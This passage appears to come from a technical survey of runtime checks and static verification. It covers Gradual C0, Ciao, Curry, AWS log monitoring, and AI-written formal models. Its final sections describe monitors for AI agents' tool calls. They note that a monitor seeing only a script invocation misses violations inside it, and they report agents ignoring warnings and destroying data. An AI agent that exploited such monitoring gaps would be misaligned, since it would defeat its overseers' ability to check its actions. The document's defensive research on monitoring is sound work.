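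The scan can be removed because of the earlier proof that a call starting with no negative balance also ends with none. The precondition check has to stay because the proof relies on the precondition, but that check reads only one balance.

The sum check has to stay until the verifier can assume that `src` and `dst` differ. If the programmer adds `src != dst` to the precondition, one comparison replaces two passes over the table.

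Developers can remove a precondition's runtime check wherever the verifier proves that the caller meets the precondition. For example, a payment screen might test the accounts and the amount just before it calls `transfer`.

| What the verifier has to work with | Checks left at each call | Balances read |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | precondition, both sums, scan for negative balances | about 3 million |
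| the precondition | precondition, both sums | about 2 million |
| a precondition that includes `src != dst` | precondition | 1 |
| a proof of that precondition at every call | none | 0 |

These deletions are safe only while the proof's assumptions hold. If an unverified script writes −5 into an account, no scan will find it. The residual checks must also stay on, because the proof about the sum assumes that the program stops when the two accounts are the same. If someone runs a Python version of the program with `-O`, which drops assertions, a self-transfer will create money again and no check will report it.

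### How symbolic execution picks the residual checks

*Gradual C0* (DiVincenzo, McCormack and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that makes these decisions automatically. It works on C0, a memory-safe subset of C for teaching, and extends the static verifier Viper. A programmer can write a question mark wherever part of a specification is missing. The tool then assumes whatever the proof needs at that point, as long as the assumption doesn't contradict the known facts. It also inserts a runtime check of the assumption.

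This can save a lot of writing. One of the paper's examples adds a node to the end of a linked list. The code and the rules the programmer wants it to follow take 18 lines, but a full proof needs another 27 lines of loop invariants, lemmas and other hints to the verifier. With Gradual C0, the programmer can leave those out and accept more runtime checks.

The tool uses *symbolic execution*, which means going through a function with symbols in place of actual values. Another example is a function that subtracts the balance of account `a2` from the balance of account `a1`:

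1. The precondition requires `a1` to hold at least as much as `a2`, and `a2` not to be negative. The tool calls the two balances p1 and p2 and records that p1 ≥ p2 ≥ 0.
2. The function sets the balance of `a1` to p1 − p2.
3. The balance of `a1` must now be at least zero. This follows from p1 ≥ p2, so the tool adds no check.
4. The balance of `a2` must also be at least zero. But `a1` and `a2` could be the same account, in which case step 2 changed this balance too. The tool has therefore discarded what it knew about `a2`, and it inserts the check `a2.balance >= 0`.

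The check in step 4 disappears if the programmer states that the accounts differ, the same fact that was missing for `transfer`. The check could never fail in this function anyway, because if the accounts are the same, the new balance is p1 − p1 = 0. DiVincenzo and colleagues accepted some such unnecessary checks to keep the algorithm simple.

If the tool can prove part of a condition, it checks only the rest at runtime. It also limits a check to the paths that need it. To do this, the program stores the outcome of an `if` in a variable and later uses that variable to decide whether to run the check.

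Gradual C0 also checks that a function uses only the data its contract gives it access to. Where it can't prove this, the running program keeps a table of the fields the current function may use, and maintaining that table can take a lot of time.

### Gradual C0 on four data structures

DiVincenzo and colleagues wrote complete, provable specifications for a sorted linked list, a binary search tree, an AVL tree (a search tree that stays balanced) and a "composite" tree, in which every node stores the size of its subtree. They then measured how long the programs took to run with only parts of those specifications.

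The possible partial specifications form a lattice, with only question marks at the bottom and the complete specification at the top. For example, a loop invariant with two parts has five versions. Four contain a question mark, either alone or with the first part, the second part or both. The fifth is the complete invariant, with no question mark.

A whole specification can have more than 2<sup>100</sup> versions, so DiVincenzo and colleagues sampled 16 random paths for each data structure, from the least complete version to the most complete. Each step along a path adds one part or removes one question mark. They ran the resulting 10,852 partial specifications at three sizes and compared them with a version that checks everything at runtime.

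| Data structure | Partial specifications | Average change in running time | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVL tree | 3,057 | −11.5% to −16.1% | +385% |
| Binary search tree | 3,473 | −21.7% to −24.7% | +436% |
| Sorted linked list | 1,745 | −18.0% to −21.0% | +603% |
| Composite tree | 2,577 | −30.1% to −34.4% | +419% |

The paper describes the average saving of 11% to 34% as a cut in overhead, although its table compares total running times. The average also covers every step from an empty specification to a complete one. Gradual C0 became clearly faster than full runtime checking only after about half of the specification was in place, so a team that stops at 30% of the specification shouldn't expect to save that much.

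The worst cases occurred when less than 20% of the specification was in place. DiVincenzo and colleagues attribute them to measurement error and to the unoptimised code that records which branches the program took. Their version with full runtime checking was also unoptimised, and optimising it might reduce the average saving.

### Why an extra rule can slow a program down

Adding to the specification often made the programs slower before it made them faster. A new rule adds a runtime check, which stays until the verifier has enough other facts to prove the rule. If the bank adds the postcondition that `transfer` changes no other account, every call has to copy and compare a million balances until the verifier can prove this.

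DiVincenzo and colleagues examined the 1% of steps that increased running time the most. Of these, 67.6% added a recursive rule, such as "this tree is in order", which a check can evaluate only by visiting the whole structure.

Another 27.9% came from removing a question mark from a contract. Without it, the contract specifies exactly which data the function may use, so the program must compute that set of fields at every call, often by walking through a tree. Running time therefore spiked when specifications were about 90% complete.

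Once the tool can prove the whole function, that work is no longer needed either. Removing a question mark therefore also caused most of the largest decreases in running time (68.2%). With a complete specification, the program runs as fast as it would with no checks.

It makes sense, then, to finish proving one frequently used function before starting the next, instead of adding a few rules everywhere. DiVincenzo and colleagues similarly recommend placing the boundaries between proved and unproved code where the program rarely crosses them.

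### Separate copies for different callers

Ferreiro, Jurjo-Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstract Call Patterns for Optimizing Run-Time Checks*, give machine-generated code as one reason to compare what programs do with what people expect. They use Ciao, the Prolog-like language in the earlier analysis of how checks grow with the data. Their experiments use classic Prolog programs and Ciao's own software, so they don't show how well the method works on AI-written code.

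The analysis approximates the values a variable can have with a description such as "list of numbers". Ferreiro and colleagues add two ideas to it. The first is to use the runtime checks. If a function checks its input and stops when the check fails, the analysis can assume that the input is valid inside the function.

The other idea is to make separate copies of a function for different kinds of calls. For example, a recursive function that searches a list or tree might check the whole remaining part on every call. With separate copies, the recursive calls go to one that omits the check, because the analysis has already proved their input valid.

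The table shows how many of the programs' asserted properties the analysis proved. LPdoc is a documentation generator with about 22,000 lines of code. The last column gives the results for one of the two ways the study made the copies.

| Programs | Standard analysis | Taking checks into account | With copies as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 classic programs | 631 of 700 (90%) | 653 of 700 (93%) | 1,254 of 1,301 (96%) |
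| 13 library modules | 339 of 749 (45%) | 446 of 749 (60%) | 1,425 of 1,945 (73%) |
| LPdoc | 82 of 195 (42%) | 123 of 195 (63%) | 193 of 273 (71%) |

The percentages in the last column make the results look better than they are, because copying a function also copies its properties. The number of unproved properties stayed at 47 for the classic programs and rose from 303 to 520 for the libraries and from 72 to 80 for LPdoc. The standard analysis also looks a little worse than it should on the libraries, because it timed out on one module, which the total counts as zero.

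The copies still saved time, because the program spends more of its time in code without checks. The geometric mean time for the classic programs was 184 milliseconds with every check on, 2.6 when the analysis took the checks into account and 1.2 with copies as well. A geometric mean keeps a few slow programs from dominating the result. The time for a program that reverses a list fell from 5,021 milliseconds to 10.8 and then to 1.1. A library for sets, where the analysis proved none of the 46 properties, still took about 270 milliseconds.

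Checking one unproved property can add more running time than checking all the others. In a program for Fourier transforms, an earlier technique left three of 95 properties unproved, and the new analysis without copies left four. The check for the extra property raised the running time from 40 to 1,303 milliseconds. A team should therefore measure running time instead of relying on the share of checks it has removed.

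The study doesn't report how long the programs take without checks, so the remaining overhead is unknown. In LPdoc, the analysis also found errors that nobody had noticed for years.

### Savings by a factor of thousands

Removing a check saves the most run time when the check does much more computation than the function it protects. In *Combining Static and Dynamic Contract Checking for Curry*, Hanus (2017) measured this in Curry, a language that combines functional and logic programming. His tool turns each contract into formulas, sends them to the SMT solver Z3 and removes the check if Z3 proves them.

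For example, the factorial function has the precondition n ≥ 0. It returns 1 if n is zero and otherwise calls itself with n − 1. At the recursive call, n is therefore at least 1, so n − 1 meets the precondition. The tool removes the check from the recursive call but keeps it for calls from outside, because another program could pass a negative number.

| Task | All checks | After removing proved checks | Speedup |
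|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first 200,000 elements of a list | 0.31 s | 0.19 s | 1.68 |
| Add the numbers up to 1,000,000 | 0.84 s | 0.22 s | 3.88 |
| Reverse a list of 10,000 elements | 1.88 s | under 0.01 s | over 188 |
| Find the element at position 50,000 | 26.33 s | 0.01 s | 2,633 |

For the first two tasks, each check is simple, so removing it saves little. The last function moves along the list one element at a time, and its precondition requires the rest of the list to be long enough. For a lookup at position 50,000, the first check goes through 50,001 elements, the next goes through 50,000, and so on, for a total of about 1.25 billion steps. Checking only the initial call from outside the function takes 50,001 steps.

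The factor of 2,633 is imprecise because Hanus reports times to the nearest hundredth of a second. His test programs are also very small.

### What the labels on AI-written code mean

When a tool delivers AI-written code that is partly proved and partly checked, users need to know which parts are proved. *FCP* (Shashank, 2026) gives each requirement its own verdict. Two AI models translate the user's request into formal rules without seeing the code or each other's work. FCP then runs the code on every input within a limited range and, where it can, proves the result for all inputs.

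For code, FCP labels a requirement "certified" if it holds on the whole range under both translations, the translations agree, and the request is neither contradictory nor ambiguous on that point. The requirement is "proved" if it also holds for all inputs. "Proved-bounded" means it holds for every sequence of calls up to a certain length. When a requirement has "failed", FCP reports an input that violates it, after replaying that input on the code. If the tools reach no conclusion, FCP reports "unknown" and never counts this as a proof.

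FCP tried to extend 2,263 verdicts beyond the limited range, and the proofs confirmed 2,245 of them for every input. Seven requirements failed on inputs outside the range. FCP could establish the other eleven only up to a bound, and four of those failed beyond it.

FCP can also find a problem before any code exists. One request was for a checkout function with free shipping from $50 and a guarantee that adding items never lowers the total. With shipping, a $49.99 cart costs $54.98, but a $50.00 cart costs only $50.00, so no program can follow both rules. Three AI models detected the conflict, and each resolved it differently. Each program passed all of its own tests, which numbered between 134 and 745, but broke one of the rules.

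Shashank planted a conflict like this in each of ten coding tasks. The models' programs broke 33 requirements, and the models' own tests missed every violation. FCP wrongly certified three of the broken requirements, all in a task where both translations and all three programs reflected the same misreading of an ambiguous phrase. A "proved" requirement can therefore be wrong if the translations and programs share a misreading of the request.

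For AI agents, FCP separates rules that ordinary code enforces from rules that depend on the model. Suppose an agent proposes payments for the bank. If ordinary code blocks every payment above 1,000, the limit is "enforced", because it holds whatever the model proposes. A rule that the agent pay only genuine invoices is "delegated" if the code leaves the model to judge which are genuine. A proof can't guarantee a delegated rule, so FCP checks it on recorded runs. A rule is "broken" if the code can violate it even when the model behaves correctly.

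Emergence AI's *VCG* uses AI agents to split a request into components and write a specification, a program and a proof for each. If Dafny accepts the proof, VCG translates the program into Python and includes a certificate. If not, VCG supplies ordinary AI-written Python that produces a warning when it runs. A file in the finished package lists which components have a proof.

The main function had a certificate for 95% of the problems in HumanEval, 70% in LeetCodeDataset and 85% in LiveCodeBench v6. But on three of the four test suites, VCG's programs passed 14 to 16 percentage points less often than programs that the same model, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote from a single prompt. Emergence AI attributes this mainly to specifications that don't match the request, one of the failures that Vempaty and colleagues describe, and partly to the problems having appeared in the model's training data.

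That explanation only partly fits the LiveCodeBench results. About 33% of VCG's programs failed there, but only 3% gave a wrong answer. Another 12% crashed, 10% ran out of time and 8% failed because of the test system or because VCG produced no program.

VCG's warning is weaker than a residual check because it only indicates that a component has no proof and doesn't evaluate the component's postcondition. A system called ETAS goes further and leaves a residual monitor in place when its static analysis is inconclusive.

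Proved components can also need protection from unproved ones. If an unproved payment screen calls a proved `transfer` with a negative amount, it violates the precondition and the proof no longer applies. Checking the precondition at runtime whenever unproved code calls `transfer` would stop the call.

| Label | What a user may conclude | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proved, or has a certificate | The code meets its written specification on every input | The specification is wrong, or the trusted base has a bug |
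| Certified by FCP | The rule holds on every input in the tested range | An input outside the range breaks it |
| Proved-bounded | The rule holds for every sequence of calls up to the bound | A longer sequence breaks it |
| Failed | A known input breaks the rule as written | The rule, not the code, may be the mistake |
| Residual check or monitor | The program reports a violation when the check detects one | The violation happens in real use, or someone has turned the check off |
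| Unverified, with a warning | The code has no proof | Anything the tests didn't cover |

### Testing invariants before proving them

A team can also use runtime checks before attempting a proof. An AI model may suggest many loop invariants, and a verifier can spend a long time on a false one without showing that it is false. One Dafny assistant from 2026 therefore tests candidate invariants on random inputs first.

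Suppose a loop processes a list of transfers with the repaired `transfer`, and a model suggests the two invariants from the Oca example: the sum of all balances stays the same, and the paying account loses `amt`. A single self-transfer disproves the second invariant, but random tests with 1,000 accounts would rarely include one. With three accounts, a third of random transfers are self-transfers, so the chance that ten transfers include none is (2/3)<sup>10</sup>, or about 1.7%. Small test cases are therefore often better for finding false invariants.

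A false invariant that passes the tests does less harm here than in Oca, which keeps such invariants as checks. Here the verifier must still prove each invariant, so a false one only wastes some time. The greater danger, as with Oca, is discarding a true requirement because a faulty program violates it. If a failing condition comes from the user's requirements rather than the model's suggestions, the tool should report the failure instead of dropping the condition.

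Running a program early can also expose errors in the specification. While working on the AVL tree, DiVincenzo and colleagues proved a helper function correct, but its precondition was too narrow for how the rest of the program used it. The function that called it, about 50 lines long, had no specification yet. They ran the program anyway, and the check of the helper's precondition failed. With a static verifier alone, they would have found the mistake only deep into the proof of the longer function and would have had to redo much of that work.

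All of this requires executable specifications. Verus, for example, leaves its specification functions out of the compiled program. To test a condition written with those functions, or use it as a residual check, a team needs an executable version, ideally with a proof that it gives the same answer as the original. Without that proof, a mistake in the executable version could make the team reject a correct invariant or miss a violation.

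## Monitors in running systems

A monitor in a running system receives inputs that nobody chose for an experiment, and its running time costs money. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has published a first-hand account of monitoring in production. AI agents raise a different problem because they run code as soon as they write it.

### Checking Amazon's logs

*Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai) describes PObserve, a tool that AWS built in 2023 to extend its use of P. P is a language for describing distributed systems, which run on many machines, as state machines that exchange messages. Engineers write a P specification of a design, and a model checker searches it for errors. AWS used this method when it changed its storage service S3 so that a read always returns the latest write, and removed several design bugs early in development.

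A correct design doesn't guarantee correct code, so PObserve checks the running service's logs against the same specification. The documentation for P describes the process:

1. A parser turns the log entries into events with timestamps.
2. A sequencer merges the events into one stream, sorted by time.
3. A distributor passes each specification the events that it covers.
4. Each specification checks whether its events follow the rules.

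PObserve uses logs that the services already write, so the program needs no new instrumentation and shouldn't slow down. AWS still has to process the logs, and someone has to write a parser for them.

Like any monitor that relies on existing logs, PObserve can't check a rule if the logs lack the data for it. Sorting log entries by timestamp can also cause errors. Suppose one server approves a payment and another sends it two milliseconds later. If the first server's clock runs five milliseconds fast, the approval appears to come after the payment, and PObserve could raise a false alarm when checking a rule that requires approval first.

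Neither source reports how many faults PObserve has found in production, how often it raises false alarms or what it costs to run. The sources show that a large company finds it practical to check production logs against formal specifications, but not how much this improves its services. They also provide no direct evidence about AI-written code, since people largely wrote these systems. Brooker and Desai mention AI models only as a future aid in writing specifications.

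AWS also uses proofs for critical security boundaries. The team behind Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what, proved security properties of a version written in Dafny. The proofs don't directly cover the production version, which is written in Rust, so the team tests it by comparing its answers with those of the Dafny version.

### Faults that real use rarely triggers

Most production inputs are routine, so error-handling code seldom runs and a monitor rarely checks it. But Brooker and Desai cite a 2014 study in which 92% of catastrophic failures in distributed systems came from mishandled nonfatal errors.

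Teams can cause errors on purpose, for example by stopping a server, and compare the system's behaviour with its specification. Amazon.com ran 733 fault-injection experiments before its Prime Day sale in 2024, although Brooker and Desai don't say how many of them used a formal specification.

A list of violations doesn't show how many others the monitor missed, but a second check can provide a rough estimate. Suppose the bank's log checker finds 20 faulty transfers in a month and a separate audit finds ten, five of which the log checker also found. The log checker caught half of the faults the audit found. If it caught half of all faults, there were about 40. The two methods together found 25, so they missed about 15.

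This estimate assumes that the two methods miss faults independently. If both use the same log, both will miss a transfer that isn't in it, and the estimate will be too low.

### Trace validation, step by step

A *formal model* describes the states a system can be in and the steps it can take between them. *Trace validation* compares the model with a log of what the running system did. A tool can do this by cutting the log into windows, each with the state before an action, the action and the state afterward. For each window, it starts the model in the earlier state, performs the action and checks whether the model allows the logged result.

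Suppose the bank's formal model moves `amt` between two different accounts and changes nothing when an account pays itself. The faulty `transfer` might produce these windows:

| Before | Action | After, in the log | Does the formal model allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 100, B = 50 | `transfer(A, B, 30)` | A = 70, B = 80 | yes |
| A = 70, B = 80 | `transfer(B, A, 10)` | A = 80, B = 70 | yes |
| A = 80, B = 70 | `transfer(A, A, 30)` | A = 110, B = 70 | no |

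The third window shows which call created money. The next window starts with the logged balance of 110, so this error doesn't make later transfers fail.

A failed window shows only that the log doesn't match the formal model. In this case the code is wrong. But if the bank introduced a fee for each transfer and nobody updated the formal model, every correct transfer would fail the check.

Microsoft, Google, Oracle and other companies use the specification language TLA+ for critical systems, according to *SYSMOBENCH* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025). The paper also cites work in which formal models of ZooKeeper's code exposed serious bugs and helped verify the fixes. *Monitoring and Verification of Multitenant Kubernetes Clusters using TLA+ Trace Checking* (2026) applies TLA+ to Kubernetes, which runs programs on groups of machines. *SYSMOBENCH* doesn't report what trace validation costs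 these companies in production, but adding Etcd, a distributed database, to its own benchmark took one person four days. Most of the work in adding a system goes into making it log the right data.

### Whether AI-written formal models match the code

An expert may need months or years to write a formal model of a large system. Cheng and colleagues built SysMoBench to test whether AI models can do this for eleven systems. It uses trace validation in the opposite direction from PObserve, treating the running code as the reference and counting a mismatch against the formal model. The conformance score is the share of the code's logged actions that the formal model reproduces without error.

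One of the systems is a spinlock, a lock that a thread keeps trying to take until it is free. Four AI models from 2025 scored between 80% and 100% on it. Etcd's version of Raft, a protocol that lets several servers agree on the same sequence of changes, was much harder. Only Claude Sonnet 4 wrote formal models of it that ran well enough to get a conformance score, and they scored 7.69% with one method and 15.38% with another.

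In *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language*, Dubray (2026) tested four newer Claude models between May and July 2026. Each wrote a formal model of the spinlock in JavaScript, and Dubray compared it with 28 windows from the real lock. In six of these windows, a thread tries to take a lock that is already held, so nothing changes.

| AI model | Windows passed, of 28 | Passed among the 22 with a change |
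|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25 (89.3%) | 19 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 14 (50.0%) | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 (50.0%) | 8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 (21.4%) | 0 |

Haiku's formal model never left its initial state, so no thread could take the lock, and the invariant that two threads can't hold it at once was still satisfied. All four formal models passed the syntax check, the search for runtime errors and every invariant. Only the comparison with the real lock exposed the differences, much as only a stronger postcondition exposes the empty `transfer`.

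An AI model can get a low score even if it understood the system. Fable 5's formal model failed all 11 windows in which a thread releases the lock. The formal model kept an extra variable for each thread's status, which the log didn't contain. When a window started partway through the log, that variable had the wrong value, so the release did nothing, but runs from the initial state worked.

After Dubray gave Fable 5 the failing windows, its revised version passed all 28. He also tried a simpler format in which the formal model is one function of the logged variables. All 40 formal models in this format passed every test on the spinlock and a second lock system. On Etcd's Raft, none of 20 first attempts passed every test, though a handwritten formal model matched all 97 windows. A team that monitored a system of that size against an AI model's first attempt would probably spend much of its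 time on false alarms.

The result also depends on how strict the comparison is. Dubray wrote a deliberately loose formal model in which any thread could become the lock's holder. The model passed all 28 windows when it only had to allow the logged result, but just 11 when it had to rule out every other result. The stricter test suits this lock, but it would wrongly reject formal models of concurrent systems in which several results are correct.

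### Checking an agent's actions

An AI agent works through tools, such as a command shell or a Python interpreter. It can write a program, run it and use the output to choose its next step within seconds, which leaves little time for review or proof. Monitors for agents usually treat each tool call as one event, no matter how many statements the call executes.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for rules about these calls. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. One example rule runs before a money transfer and asks the user for confirmation if the recipient isn't a verified family member. AgentSpec also inspects the source text of an agent's Python code before the code runs, for instance to find web addresses outside an approved list.

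Wang and colleagues gave an agent risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent submitted 422 programs, and AgentSpec's rules flagged 333 of them (79%). The share rises to 91% without two categories whose programs didn't contain the intended fault. On inspection, Wang and colleagues judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless. They had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks, so the rules might catch a smaller share of risks that nobody had described.

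Some violations involve several actions, none of which is forbidden by itself. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, give the example of an agent that must validate a file before using it. In VIGIL, an AI model translates written instructions into formal rules, and the SMT solver Z3 checks the agent's actions so far against them. In 152 recorded runs, VIGIL caught 69 of 72 violations and raised false alarms on eight of 80 correct runs. In one false alarm, the instructions restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the translated rule left out "bulk", so VIGIL flagged the move of a single appointment.

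Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, describes AgenticRV, which connects different monitors to the same agent. AgenticRV records blocked attempts separately from completed actions, so a blocked agent can get the missing approval and try again. Without separate records, a monitor that stays in a "violation" state, like the earlier automaton for closed files, would reject everything after one blocked attempt.

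### What a check costs per action

The three systems measured different parts of the cost:

| System | What the time covers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Evaluating conditions for an action by a code agent | 2.83 ms |
| AgenticRV | A guarded tool call with no monitor | 0.298 ms |
| AgenticRV | The same call with one monitor | 0.574 ms |
| AgenticRV | The same call with eight monitors | 1.167 ms |
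| VIGIL | Reading a trace and checking it with the solver | 0.33 s |
| VIGIL | The same work plus translating the rules | 4.38 s |

AgenticRV's monitors returned an answer immediately, so its figures cover the framework but not the evaluation of a real rule. AgentSpec also takes 1.42 milliseconds to load a rule, and any wait for a user's confirmation adds to the delay.

These checks are slower than the compiled per-statement monitors described earlier, but they run far less often. Code agents in Wang and colleagues' experiment ran for an average of 25.4 seconds, so ten checks at 2.83 milliseconds each would add only about 0.1%. At the same speed, checking every statement in a program that executed ten million of them would take almost eight hours.

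As with whole programs, the relative slowdown depends on how long the monitored work takes. AgenticRV's instrumentation and one monitor raised the time for a trivial workflow from 0.223 to 1.333 milliseconds, making it about 6 times as long. Adding the same 1.1 milliseconds to a five-second command would lengthen it by about 0.02%.

VIGIL takes much longer because a single call to an AI model accounts for 92.5% of its time. Li and colleagues call the monitoring "effectively free" for agents, but by their figures the average shell command takes four to six seconds, about as long as one complete VIGIL check. An agent that made 50 calls would wait more than three and a half minutes if each needed a complete check, or about 17 seconds with stored rules.

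### What happens inside a script

A monitor that checks whole actions can miss violations inside them. In one violation that VIGIL missed, the instructions required an integrity check between creating an archive and deleting the original file. A script called `secure_archive.py` created an unencrypted archive and deleted the original immediately, but VIGIL recorded only that the agent had run a script.

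The same could happen at the bank if an agent wrote a script containing the faulty `transfer` and used it to process 10,000 payments. The monitor would approve the single command that runs the script, and the self-transfers inside it would create money. AgentSpec would inspect the script's text before it ran, but couldn't tell from the text which payments would have the same account as sender and recipient.

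The bank could avoid this by checking the sum in the system that stores the balances, whatever script the agent runs. A check on the agent's action would still be useful for rules that can't be checked from the balances, such as a requirement that a person approve the payments.

### Use outside the laboratory

Li and colleagues also ran VIGIL on 216 executions of "skills" (packages of instructions and scripts for agents) published by companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks. VIGIL raised 44 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 34 violations. In one run, an agent ignored a warning and saved a spreadsheet in a way that destroyed its formulas. In another, NVIDIA's instructions set no limit on how often an agent could resubmit a failed job to expensive processors.

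Li and colleagues used real skills but replaced the external tools with stand-ins that only logged each call. The study therefore shows that published instructions can lead to violations. It doesn't show how often customers encounter them or whether people would keep VIGIL switched on.

None of these systems monitors deployed AI-written code against that code's own formal invariants. PObserve comes closest, because it checks a service in production against its specification using only the service's logs, so it doesn't matter who wrote the code. To use it on an AI-written service, a team would still need a specification that doesn't repeat the AI model's mistakes.
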